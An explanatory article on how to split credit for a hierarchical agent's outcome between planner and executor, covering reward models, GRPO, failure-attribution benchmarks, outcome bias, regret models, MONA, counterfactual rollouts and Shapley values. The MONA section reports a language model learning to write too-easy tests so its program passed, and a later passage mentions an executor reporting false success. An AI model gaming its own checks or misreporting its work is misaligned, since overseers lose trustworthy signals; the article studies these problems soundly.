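# Dividing blame between planner and executor when a hierarchical agent fails

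## What does it mean to split one outcome between a planner and an executor?

A hierarchical agent is an AI system that divides a task between two levels, a planner and an executor. The planner reads the task and decides what to do, either writing a whole plan or giving the executor one intermediate target, called a subgoal, at a time. The executor carries out these instructions by running searches, calling tools and writing code. The planner is also called a manager, orchestrator or lead agent, and the executor a worker or subagent. In current systems both are usually large language models. *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a single model for both roles, which writes a subgoal and then an action at each turn, so the division can be between kinds of decision as well as between separate models.

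Users of a hierarchical agent usually see and judge only the finished product. Working out which decisions were responsible for that result is the problem of credit assignment. It is awkward here because a single judgement must be used to train two policies, the planner and the executor (a policy is whatever picks the next action, here a language model).

Anthropic's engineering post *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a typical failure. A lead agent splits up the user's question and passes the parts to subagents, which search the web in parallel. In early versions, the lead agent gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. A user who wanted to know about 2025 might then receive a thin report, with a third of it about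 the wrong year, and rate it "bad".

The instruction was vague, so perhaps the planner is at fault. But a better subagent might have noticed the ambiguity and covered both periods, so the executor may be at fault instead, or both may be. It could also be bad luck, because Anthropic found that its agents behave differently from run to run even on identical prompts, and the same instruction might have produced a decent report on another run. Users also complained of agents "not finding obvious information", and the engineers could not at first tell whether the agents were writing bad queries, choosing poor sources or hitting broken tools. In the semiconductor case, they decided the plan was at fault and taught the lead agent to give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on sources and clear boundaries. That repair was sensible, but it doesn't show that the subagents were blameless.

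A rollout is one complete run of the executor on a task, usually under a given plan. The user's "bad" is outcome-level feedback, meaning a rating or preference about the final result with no separate judgement of the plan or the execution. Good ratings are as hard to interpret as bad ones. The Kimi Team at Moonshot trained an orchestrator to direct many subagents at once. Its report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), notes that a correct final answer does not guarantee that the subagents worked flawlessly, and that a wrong one does not mean they all erred.

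### From a rating to a training signal

When the feedback comes from people, developers usually fit a reward model to it first. This is a model that learns from human judgements to score outcomes or behaviour, so that training can go on without a person rating every attempt. The standard recipe, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in detail, starts from pairs: someone looks at two outputs and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each output has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a judge preferring output i to output j is

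P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)).

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises an output's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, since adding ten points to every output wouldn't change the probabilities. Each output gets a single score, and the procedure doesn't assign any part of it to the plan.

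Whether a policy should repeat a decision depends on how the resulting score compares with what the policy normally gets. The advantage measures this as the expected result after the decision minus the expected result before it, where the latter is averaged over everything the policy might have done. Training raises the probability of decisions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

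Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a very common method for language models, estimates the baseline by having the model attempt the same task several times and averaging the rewards. This avoids training a second network to predict the reward. To get each attempt's advantage, GRPO subtracts the average from that attempt's reward and, in the usual version, divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four attempts score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1.

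The drawback, as Zhang (2026) points out in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, is that every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt receives the same advantage. Agents often run for ten to over a hundred turns, so if one wrong tool call at turn three makes the attempt fail, dozens of correct steps after it receive the same penalty. When this method is applied to the whole transcript of a hierarchical agent, the plan receives the same advantage as every search. Much of this unfairness averages out over enough attempts, because a good plan will appear more often among a group's successes than among its failures. The objection to a shared advantage is therefore mainly that it is noisy, and the noise gets worse as runs get longer.

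### The value of a plan

The planner should learn from the plan value, V(x, p; E), which is the expected outcome on task x when executor E carries out plan p. This is an average over executor noise, the variation in outcome between runs of the same plan by the same executor.

The E in this expression can't be dropped, because a plan produces no report until somebody carries it out, and a plan that suits a strong programmer may be useless to a weak one. As Peng and colleagues put it, the quality of the low-level execution determines whether a subgoal is effective. Zhang makes the more general point that credit for a decision has a definite meaning only against a stated alternative and a stated policy for everything that happens afterwards, so changing either changes the credit. In Moonshot's training run, for example, the Kimi Team saved computation by first training the orchestrator with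 small subagents and only later moving to larger ones, so the same plan may well have had a different value after the switch.

In this invented example, a planner can choose between two plans for a task, and the executor is careful in half of its runs and careless in the other half. The entries are the chances of success.

| | Careful execution | Careless execution | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 90% | 50% | 70% |
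| Plan B | 60% | 40% | 50% |

The last column gives the plan values for this executor, 70% for A and 50% for B. The first two columns can also represent two different executors, one always careful and one always careless. Each column then gives the plan values for its executor.

Plan A is better in every column, but by how much depends on the execution. Choosing A over B raises the success rate by 30 points with a careful executor and by 10 with a careless one. In the worst case, plan B carried out carelessly, the success rate is 40%. Improving the plan alone adds 10 points and improving the execution alone adds 20, so if the two contributions added up, improving both would give 70%. The table shows 90%. The remaining 20 points appear only when a good plan is executed well, and whether the planner or the executor gets credit for them depends on which improvement is made first. The ranking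 of plans can also depend on the execution. An ambitious plan that succeeded 95% of the time with careful execution and 20% with careless execution would beat A in the first column and lose to B in the second.

Now suppose the planner picks A and B equally often, so that 60% of all runs succeed, and one run fails. By Bayes' rule, there is a 38% chance that the executor carried out plan B carelessly, a 31% chance that it carried out plan A carelessly, and a 25% chance that it carried out plan B carefully. In the remaining 6% of cases, the planner chose the better plan and the executor carried it out carefully. The failure alone doesn't rule out any of these four cases. Among successful runs, about one in six comes from careless execution of the worse plan.

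Giving each level its own advantage would do much better than having both share one number. Peng and colleagues define the planner's advantage as the expected return after it chooses a subgoal, minus the expected return before. The executor's advantage is the expected return after an action, minus the expected return given the subgoal alone. In a failed run of plan A with careless execution, for example, choosing A raised the chance of success from 60% to 70%, so the planner's advantage is +10 points. Carelessness then lowered the chance to 50%, so the executor's advantage is −20. The remaining 50-point drop, from an even chance to failure, was luck. If both levels shared one number, measured against the average of 60%, the planner would receive −60 even though it made the right choice.

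That calculation works only because the table is known. A developer with a single bad report has none of these figures.

### Three meanings of blame

People who ask whether the planner or the executor caused a failure may want to know what went wrong in that run, how good the plan was in expectation, or which part of the system to change through training. These questions can have different answers for the same run.

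Research on failure attribution studies what caused a run to fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. If several mistakes meet this definition, the paper assigns blame to the earliest. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps the same rule and describes it as following the benchmark's annotation protocol. The rule is a convention, and in hierarchical agents it shifts blame toward the planner. Because the planner acts first, it takes the blame whenever a better plan and a better search by the executor would each have saved the run.

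*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule that can give the opposite answer, which is to look for the earliest moment at which failure became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent responsible for checking facts misses it, the rule blames the checker, because the run was still recoverable until then. If the semiconductor system had such a checker and it missed the problem, the blame would move from the vague instruction to the checker, even with the rest of the log unchanged. Experts using their own judgement don't converge on one rule either. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that its expert annotators disagreed about which step had induced the failure in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different ideas of what a correct run would have looked like. In one example,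 one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code.

Executor noise makes the question harder. Zhang and colleagues imagine that the later steps also become correct after the correction, but a real executor may still make mistakes. Suppose a run of plan B fails with careless execution. If we swap in plan A and the executor stays careless, the new run succeeds half the time. We can then give only a probability that the plan "caused" the failure, not a yes-or-no answer.

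A plan's expected value depends on how it performs over many runs, including the ones that succeed. When plan A fails through carelessness, its value is still 70%. Failure attribution can't measure that value because it starts from failed runs. An investigator could trace every failure of plan A to its true cause and still not know whether A was a better choice than B without also counting how often each plan succeeds.

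Which part to change depends on what each part could do instead. In the example, a planner that learned always to choose A would raise the overall success rate from 60% to 70%. An executor that learned always to be careful would raise it to 75%, and both changes together would raise it to 90%. By that measure, changing the executor would help slightly more, whatever caused the last bad report. But the executor may not be trainable. *Kimi K2.5* describes freezing the subagents and updating only the orchestrator to avoid this ambiguity over credit. If a frozen subagent botches a search, the subagent caused the failure, but only the planner can learn from it, by giving that subagent a different sort of task or describing the task better. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, finds that researchers still grade attribution methods mostly on whether they locate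 the right agent or step, which is only weakly connected to repair.

Knowing the cause of a failure is often enough for an engineer. Someone at Anthropic could read the logs, find the vague instruction and write a better one. Training requires a number for each decision that reflects how well it does on average compared with the alternatives, and a way to determine which policy that number should update. A correct explanation of one failure may not provide either.

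Old logs may not show which plan is better either. Suppose the planner uses plan A at busy hours, when the executor cuts its searches short, and plan B at quiet hours, when the executor is careful. The logs will show A succeeding 50% of the time and B 60%, and a developer who trusts them will train the planner to prefer B, even though B is worse under either kind of execution. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang) gives a general proof by constructing two worlds that produce identical logs of text, actions and outcomes, although the action helps in one and hurts in the other. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of work on teams of agents, describes a further gap for planners. When an orchestrator creates a subagent, the run holds no record of how the same situation would have gone without one. Estimating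 the effect of that choice requires either runs that cover both branches or assumptions strong enough to replace them.

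## Can a person, or a model reading the log, tell which of the two failed?

The simplest way to find out whether the planner or the executor failed is to ask someone who knows the task. *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Le, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) introduces hierarchical guidance, a training method based on this idea. An expert reviews each run and judges the planner and the executor in a fixed order.

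The expert first checks whether the run achieved its overall goal. If it did, both levels pass and the review ends. If it didn't, the expert names the right subgoal at every point where the planner had to choose one, and the planner trains on those corrections. The expert then goes through the planner's subgoals in order, checking whether the executor reached each one. At the first subgoal the executor missed, the expert writes out the correct actions for it to train on. The review stops at the planner's first wrong subgoal, so the expert never corrects the executor for what it did under a wrong subgoal.

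It is much easier to see that a robot has reached the elevator than to write out every step of its route, and most of the savings come from this. Suppose a run has ten subgoals with ten actions each. An expert who labels every action gives 100 labels. Under hierarchical guidance, the expert gives ten subgoal labels, makes at most ten quick checks and labels the ten actions for one missed subgoal, which adds up to 30. In general, the cost relative to labelling every action is proportional to

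(H + L) / (H × L),

where H is the number of subgoals in a run and L the number of actions per subgoal. When H and L are equal, the saving grows with the square root of the run's length. The proof compares upper limits on the two costs, and it leaves out the pass-or-fail check that both methods make on every run.

Le and colleagues tested the method on mazes of 16 rooms, where a subgoal was "go to the room to the north" and an action was a single step. The trained agent solved nearly all new mazes after fewer than 1,000 training episodes, with a fraction of the action labels that ordinary imitation learning needed. But the "expert" was a program that computed the best route, so the experiment shows how much labeling the method can save when the judge is never wrong.

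Le and colleagues also tried a version in which the expert corrects only the planner and the executor learns by trial and error. On the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the executor learned the first three of four subgoals in 81 of 100 attempts, though in almost half of the attempts it never mastered the last one. An earlier method that trained both levels by trial and error never mastered the second subgoal, fetching a key. Le and colleagues blamed bad subgoals, which filled the executor's training data with useless experience. Executor failures also added to the work of training the planner. In the maze, an executor that learned by trial and error failed more often at first, and the expert had to label the planner's choices again after each failed run.

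Under hierarchical guidance, the expert's opinion of the right subgoal decides whether the planner or the executor is blamed. If a run fails after the planner chose an unusual subgoal that would have worked just as well, the planner still gets a correction. If the subgoal the expert considers right is too hard for this particular executor, the executor is blamed every time. That is reasonable if the executor can improve, but if the developer has frozen it, the planner should learn to choose easier subgoals, and the expert's labels will train it to keep choosing the hard one.

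In *VeriLA*, Sung, Kim and Zhang (2025) kept the same order of questions for language model agents. In their system, a planner splits a maths problem into small steps and hands each one to a specialist agent, such as one that only subtracts. A separate verifier, trained on human labels, then judges each specialist's work. In one example, an agent has to subtract three eggs from 16 and gets five, after which the next two agents return nothing. All three agents failed, but only the first made a mistake of its own. The researchers had first removed every invalid plan by hand, so the verifiers judged execution only under plans that a person had found sound.

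### How people judge once they know the result

Most users judge an agent without expert knowledge or a checklist, and seeing the result changes their opinion of the decisions that led to it. Baron and Hershey described this outcome bias in 1988. They gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, including everything the decision-maker had known at the time, and told them the outcome. The students rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the outcome was good. Those who were asked whether outcomes should count said no, but they counted them anyway. A much larger preregistered replication, published in 2023, found the bias again.

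A judgment of the plan made after a failed run will therefore partly reflect the failure. With enough runs of each plan, the resulting error may be small, unless some plans regularly get worse execution, as plan A did at busy hours.

People can also make the opposite mistake of excusing a failure too readily, at least when they are the executor. McDougle and colleagues (2016) had people choose repeatedly between two targets, one of which paid out less often but paid more. When participants pressed a key to choose, they tended to avoid the target that often paid nothing. When they reached for the target instead, so that a missing payout looked like a missed reach, the preference reversed. Participants seem to have blamed their reaching for the loss and continued to think well of the target. This happened even when the researchers told them that their movements didn't affect the outcome.

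The brain appears to need an estimate of its own execution errors to tell a bad plan from bad execution. A 2022 review, *Mechanisms of Human Motor Learning Do Not Function Independently*, describes work by Therrien and colleagues that splits the variation in people's movements into deliberate exploration and motor noise. On their account, people who succeed learn from the variation they chose and ignore the noise. Patients with cerebellar degeneration, which impairs this estimate, behaved as though they attributed too much of the variation to noise, and learned more slowly. A user rating a finished report has no comparable signal about what happened inside the executor.

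It also isn't always right to excuse the plan when execution goes wrong, because some plans are harder to carry out than others. In the earlier invented example, a judge who throws out every careless run will prefer the ambitious plan, which succeeds in 95% of the remaining runs, to plan A, which succeeds in 90%. But this executor is careless half the time, and in those runs the ambitious plan succeeds only 20% of the time and plan A 50%. Over all runs, the ambitious plan succeeds 57.5% of the time and plan A 70%. A planner trained on that judge's verdicts would learn to write plans for a more careful executor than the one it has.

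### What a preference between two runs expresses

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, so a developer has to decide what people mean when they prefer one run to another. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares the usual assumption, that people prefer the run with more total reward, with the alternative that they prefer the run with less regret, meaning its decisions fell less far short of the best available. If somebody buys a lottery ticket and wins, the purchase rates well by total reward but counts as a mistake by regret.

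The regret of a single decision is

regret = V*(s) − Q*(s, a).

Here V*(s) is the expected total reward from situation s if every later decision is the best possible, and Q*(s, a) is the expected total reward if the next decision is a and every decision after it is the best possible. The regret of a run is the sum of the regrets of its decisions. Both models use the same S-shaped curve as the Bradley-Terry model to turn the difference between two runs into the chance of preferring one of them.

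The summed-reward model is easy to apply to a good plan that the executor carried out badly. If the run failed, it scores 0 and loses to any successful run, including a lucky run of a bad plan. The regret model takes more calculation. In the earlier example with plans A and B, B succeeds 60% of the time with careful execution and 40% with careless execution, and the best possible run has a 90% chance of success. The losses, in percentage points, are as follows.

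| | Lost by choosing the plan | Lost by careless execution | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, careful | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan A, careless | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Plan B, careful | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Plan B, careless | 30 | 20 | 50 |

The table doesn't show whether the run succeeded, because regret ignores luck. A judge who follows this model prefers a failed, careless run of plan A to a successful, careless run of plan B. The columns also divide the blame as a developer would want, but the judge reports only a preference, which depends on the totals. A judge comparing a careless run of plan A, with 40 points of regret, to a careful run of plan B, with 30, will choose B. A planner that trains on that choice moves toward the worse plan.

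The result changes if the judge treats the executor's carelessness as bad luck. The only decision is then which plan to use. Plan A has no regret and plan B has 20 points of regret (70% minus 50%), so the judge prefers A however the runs went. The regret model therefore helps the planner only if raters treat the executor as part of the planner's environment and know how reliable it is. If they imagine an ideal executor instead, they will favour the ambitious plan, as the over-forgiving judge did.

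Knox and colleagues checked the two models against 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who compared short clips of a delivery van on a grid. The regret model had an average prediction loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing (lower is better). This means the regret model typically gave about a 57% probability to the choice people made, and the summed-reward model about 54%. The lead is modest, and we can learn little from it about bad execution, because the van always went where its driver steered it and no good decision could turn out badly by chance. People whose choices fit the regret model showed that they cared about where the van was at the end of the clip, for instance whether it was now closer to its destination.

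Knox and colleagues suspected that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on how they are asked. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) by changing the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people's judgments slightly but significantly toward summed reward, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not move them significantly toward regret.

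They then added chance to the game with tunnels that send the van to a random exit. This version comes closest to a good plan with unlucky execution. The question about decision-making again had no significant effect. Asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" did move people toward regret, although the researchers had meant it to produce a third pattern, in which people judge by how much the van's prospects improved. Each group had only nine or ten people, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. Still, it isn't safe to assume that the right wording will make raters forgive bad luck.

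More intrusive methods worked better. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues displayed each clip's regret on the screen, or taught people to calculate it, preferences moved clearly toward the regret model. Displaying regret requires knowing the true reward, which a developer collecting ratings doesn't know. The training didn't carry over to a different game, perhaps because calculating regret had tired people out. Untrained people's preferences were also fairly close to regret already, which left less room for improvement.

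### Can a language model read the log instead?

Experts who read the whole log can judge more than the result, but they are slow. For the Who&When benchmark, Zhang and colleagues collected 184 logs of failed runs, and three experts marked the agent responsible and the step where it made its decisive error. The work took about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per log, and each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of the verdicts.

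Of these logs, 126 come from small teams of agents, each assembled by a program for a single question, and have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system in which an Orchestrator directs several specialists, including a web-browsing agent called WebSurfer. These logs have up to 130 steps. They are the better test here because one agent clearly plans and the others execute.

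Zhang and colleagues first tried GPT-4o. When it read a whole Magentic-One log at once, without knowing the correct answer to the task, it named the right agent 53% of the time but the right step only 3.5% of the time. When it read one step at a time and stopped at the first apparent error, it named the right step 9% of the time but the right agent only 33% of the time. It seems to take an overview to name the agent and close attention to detail to find the step. Reasoning models didn't solve the problem either. OpenAI's o1 was better than GPT-4o at finding steps but worse at naming agents from the whole log.

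Two later methods give the model more structure. *Scope Delineation Before Localization* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) first draws up a short list of suspicious steps, then has the model reread the whole log with that list. Warning signs include an executor that tries to end the task, which only the planner may do, and a planner that repeats a command. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIEF, a system in which a model divides the log into subtasks and writes down what would count as success for each. CHIEF then works backwards from the failed subtasks to an agent and a step, and tries to rule out errors that came from further upstream.

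The figures below are for the Magentic-One logs, when the judge doesn't know the correct answer.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, whole log (Zhang and colleagues) | 53% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time (Zhang and colleagues) | 33% | 9% |
| GPT-4o with a list of suspicious steps (Sun and colleagues) | 63% | 28% |
| CHIEF with DeepSeek-V3.2 (Wang and colleagues) | 72% | 29% |

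When given the correct answer, CHIEF named the right agent in 78% of cases. It found the right step about half the time on the short logs. These scores come from models that are no longer the strongest, and because there are fewer than 60 Magentic-One logs, each figure for naming the agent could easily be off by ten points. On those logs, a method that re-runs the task many times found the exact step more often than CHIEF when both had the correct answer, reaching 41%.

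Some of the improvement also has little to do with understanding the failure. When Sun and colleagues gave GPT-4o a random list of "suspicious" steps as a control, it named the right agent 63% of the time, the same rate as with the expert rules. The rules did help it find the right step, raising accuracy from 15% to 28%.

None of these scores measures how often a judge confuses the planner with the executor. A judge with 72% accuracy might make both kinds of mistake equally often, or it might make mostly one kind. Suppose executors caused 70 of 100 failures and the planner caused 30. A judge that caught all 70 executor failures but only two of the planner's would score 72%, and would be almost useless for training the planner. Collecting more verdicts won't cancel out errors that mostly go in one direction.

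Zhang and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison by counting how often the experts and each of three GPT-4o methods for reading the log blamed each Magentic-One agent. The experts and all three methods blamed WebSurfer most often. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the methods' verdicts are more useful in aggregate than individually. An engineer deciding which agent to repair first could well use such a ranking. It's weaker evidence for training, because two judges can agree that WebSurfer fails most often and still disagree about most of the individual runs.

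Locating the error only roughly doesn't help much, because when the planner and executor take turns, an answer that is one step off can blame the wrong one. Scores for finding the step improve a lot when near misses count as correct, reaching 43% for GPT-4o when it reads the whole log and is allowed to be off by up to five steps.

CHIEF has an explicit rule for deciding whether the planner or the executor is responsible when a run gets stuck in a loop. The planner is responsible if it keeps giving the same command after repeated error messages, and the executor is responsible if it keeps failing while the planner proposes sensible changes. This seems right for an executor that will fail the same way every time. With a noisy executor, the rule can wrongly assign blame to the planner, because repeating an instruction that works half the time is often worthwhile and may be the planner's best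 option.

Other cases don't fit any simple rule. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which the user wanted somewhere within a five-minute walk and the answer ignored this limit. In the caption to their example, they write that the Orchestrator marked the requirement and WebSurfer overlooked it, but in the main text they call it unclear whether the Orchestrator left something out or WebSurfer was negligent. A reader could defend either view, depending on how plainly a planner has to repeat a requirement before the executor becomes responsible for it.

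Some failures may be neither planning failures nor execution failures. *TRACE* (Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues) sorted failures from about 10,000 agent runs into problems with plans and actions, problems with monitoring, and problems with evaluating the outcome. Suppose an executor fails but reports success, and the planner accepts the report. The plan may have been good, and the execution error may have been minor and easy to fix if either of them had detected it.

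### Approving the plan before it runs

A reviewer who reads the plan before the executor starts can't be swayed by the result. In the semiconductor example, such a reviewer could have rejected the lead agent's instruction as too vague before any subagent began searching.

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a training method along these lines, called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a decision gets credit for everything that follows from it. Under MONA, an overseer scores each proposed step on how useful it is likely to be in the long run, which is the "non-myopic" approval. The optimisation is "myopic" because the step gets no credit or blame for what happens later.

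MONA was designed to prevent a different problem, in which an agent learns a series of steps that earns a high reward in a way its developers didn't intend. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and its reward depended on whether the program passed those tests. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy. MONA avoided this because the model was no longer rewarded for its choice of tests when the program passed them.

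In a hierarchical agent, the planner's advantage can be the approval its plan receives minus the average approval of its plans for the same task. The executor can train separately on whether it carried out the approved plan. No one has to divide credit for the final outcome between the two, and a careless executor can't lower the planner's score.

A planner trained on a reviewer's judgment can learn only what the reviewer can foresee. If the reviewer sees no point in an odd-looking plan, training will discourage it even if it would succeed 95% of the time. The reviewer will also keep approving a plan that reads well but always fails. Feedback based on outcomes is noisy, but it would eventually correct both mistakes.

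One reply is that people can often recognise a good decision that they couldn't have made themselves. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with Deep TAMER, in which people watch an agent and rate its actions as it goes. The trained agent ended up better at the task than the people who had rated it, so approval doesn't limit an agent to its reviewers' level of skill. However, the raters could see the effects of earlier actions, while someone approving a long research plan in advance has much less information to judge by.

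The training method also has to treat approval the way the reviewer means it. The same survey describes evidence that people's feedback depends on how well the agent is already doing, so they praise an action less once it has become routine. Such feedback resembles an advantage more than a fixed score. In simulations, whether a method learned successfully depended heavily on whether it used the feedback as the trainer intended. Asking reviewers to compare two plans for the same task would avoid part of this difficulty, since they would judge both plans by the same standard.

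Reviewers can also learn from outcomes, even if the planner doesn't train on them directly. After watching fifty plans of a certain kind fail, a sensible reviewer will stop approving them. The reviewer's limited foresight therefore matters less over time, and the reviewer can wait for a pattern before reacting to any single bad run. But the reviewer still has to work out whether the plan or the executor caused those fifty failures.

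## What does re-running a task with one part changed show?

A developer who can run the task again can test what caused a failure instead of inferring it from a log. In the semiconductor example, the developer could give the same vague instruction to a better subagent, or a clearer instruction to the same subagent, and see which change produces a good report. A run that changes one part and holds the rest fixed is called a counterfactual rollout.

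Developers use four main designs, and each answers a different question.

| What changes | What stays the same | Question |
|---|---|---|
| The executor | The plan | Would this plan work in better hands? |
| The plan | The executor | Which plan is better for this executor? |
| The plan disappears | The executor | Does having a plan help this executor at all? |
| One field of the plan | The other fields and the executor | Is this part of the plan worth having? |

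*DCAS* (2026), a study of coding agents, combines two of these designs. The same model tries to fix a software problem under three conditions: seeing only a description of the problem, first writing its own plan of up to eight steps, and following a plan by a stronger model such as Claude Opus 4.5. Comparing the first two conditions shows whether planning helps this model, and comparing the last two shows whether a better planner would help it more.

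Holding the rest fixed is hard because the executor's behaviour is partly random. Suppose plan B from the earlier example fails under careless execution, and the developer wants to know whether plan A would have succeeded. If the developer starts again with plan A, the executor may be careful this time, and the chance of success is 70%. If the executor stays careless, the chance is 50%. If every other random factor also repeats, it may be lower still. Out of 100 careless runs, B succeeds in 40 and A in 50. If A succeeds in every run where B does, it succeeds in only ten of the 60 runs where B fails, or 17%.

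*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) shows how to re-run a task with a different instruction but the same randomness. A language model picks each token by combining its probabilities with random numbers, so a developer who saves those numbers can replay them with the new instruction. The randomness of the outside world is harder to reproduce, because the developer has to infer it from what happened, using a simulator. In a test where an agent configured an emulated 5G network, this method estimated how a different instruction would have affected the network's speed in the same episode, with about half the error of running the new instruction afresh.

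This precision matters for explaining one particular failure, but training needs only the plan's value, which enough fresh runs estimate correctly.

### Rewarding each agent for the difference it makes

The idea is older than language models. Wolpert and Tumer's *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999) describes the "wonderful life utility", which rewards each member of a team for how much worse the team would have done if that member "had never existed". Later work on difference rewards compares what an agent did with a default action:

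D = r(all actions as taken) − r(the same actions, with this agent's replaced by the default).

An action that raises an agent's difference reward, D, always raises the team's reward, because the subtracted term doesn't depend on what the agent did. But Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* that difference rewards usually require an extra simulation for each agent, and that it is often unclear what the default action should be.

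Their method, COMA, avoids both problems with a critic, a learned model that predicts the team's reward for any combination of actions. Instead of a default, COMA uses the average over everything the agent might have done, weighted by how likely the agent was to do it:

advantage = Q(actions taken) − Σ π(u′) × Q(u′, with the other agents' actions unchanged).

Here Q is the critic's prediction, u′ stands for each action the agent could take, and π(u′) is the probability that it takes that action. In the running example, the planner picks A and B equally often. When it picks A and the executor is careless, the planner's advantage is 50 minus the average of 50 and 40, or +5. When it picks A and the executor is careful, the planner's advantage is 90 minus 75, or +15. The average of the two is +10, the same as in the earlier calculation. The careless executor's advantage under plan A is also the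 same as before, at 50 minus 70, or −20.

In that careless run, the two credits add up to −15, although the expected success rate fell by only ten points, from 60% to 50%. COMA's credits don't have to add up to the total change. This doesn't harm training, because each agent's credit only has to push that agent in the right direction.

COMA doesn't carry over directly to a planner and an executor, though, because the executor acts after reading the plan. Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on units in the video game *StarCraft*, which all act at the same moment, so it makes sense to change one unit's action and leave the others alone. If the plan changes, the executor's old searches may no longer make sense, so the developer has to keep the same executor and let it act again.

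### Splitting a gain between the plan and its execution

Suppose a developer replaces plan B with plan A and a careless executor with a careful one, and the success rate rises from 40% to 90%. Re-running the task with one change at a time shows the success rate after each change, but how much of the 50-point gain each change gets credit for still depends on which one comes first.

| Order of changes | Credit to the plan | Credit to the executor |
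|---|---|---|
| Plan first | 10 (40% to 50%) | 40 (50% to 90%) |
| Executor first | 30 (60% to 90%) | 20 (40% to 60%) |
| Average (Shapley value) | 20 | 30 |

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages over all possible orders. For a system with n parts, the credit to part i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

S is any set of the other parts that the developer has already replaced, |S| is the number of parts in it, and v(S) is the success rate with those parts replaced. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of replacement in which exactly those parts come before i. With two parts there are two orders, so each counts for half.

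The method is attractive because the credits always add up to the total gain. But the averaging gives every order equal weight, so it splits equally the 20 points that come from combining a good plan with good execution. Nothing about the agent justifies an equal split. If the developer has to keep the careless executor, switching to plan A is worth only ten points, which is less than its averaged credit.

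Training a planner requires the difference in plan value for its actual executor. In the running example that is also 20 points (70% minus 50%), but only because this executor is careful half the time. If it were careful 80% of the time, plan A would succeed in 82% of runs and plan B in 56%, a difference of 26 points, while the Shapley credit would still be 20.

Averaging can even hide the fact that a plan helps with one executor and hurts with another. Switching from plan B to the ambitious plan from the earlier example gains 35 points with a careful executor (60% to 95%) and loses 20 with a careless one (40% to 20%). The plan's Shapley credit is the average of these, +7.5 points, which would mislead anyone whose executor is usually careless.

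Yang, Huang and colleagues applied this split to language model agents in *Who's the MVP?* (2025). Their agents have four modules, for planning, reasoning, action and reflection, and a small model, Llama 3 8B, initially runs all four. To calculate each module's credit, the researchers test the model they want to evaluate in every possible combination of modules. This takes 16 versions of the agent, and the number doubles with each extra module.

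What the credit means depends on what the developer swaps in. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) covers all 32 combinations of five components, but it adds or removes each component instead of changing the model behind it. With an 8-billion-parameter model, planning had a slightly negative credit, −0.03 on questions that require combining several facts and −0.06 on school maths, on a scale from 0 to 1. Tool use had credits of +0.18 and +0.19, respectively. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, a strong model could therefore earn a high planning credit for planning better than Llama 3 8B, even on a task where the agent would do best without a plan.

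### Rewarding the planner for the executor's improvement

In *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that a capable executor can rescue a poor plan by using its own planning ability. If the planner's reward is the executor's score, the poor plan then gets a high reward. Their training method, EAGLET, first trains the planner on example plans, then rewards a plan for improving on what the executor does alone.

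1. The planner, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, writes eight plans for a task.
2. Two executors attempt the task with each plan and without one. Both are also versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The "novice" is the standard model, and the "expert" has had extra training on this kind of task. Neither changes while the planner trains.
3. For each executor, the plan earns 1 if the executor completes more of the task with it than without it, and 0 otherwise.
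4. EAGLET multiplies this by 1.2^(n − m), where n is the number of steps the executor took without the plan and m the number with it.
5. The planner's reward is the sum for the two executors, plus one point if the plan is in the right format. GRPO then compares the eight plans with each other.

Suppose the novice fails after 30 steps without the plan but succeeds in 26 with it, and the expert succeeds either way. The plan then scores 1.2⁴, or about 2.07, with the novice and zero with the expert.

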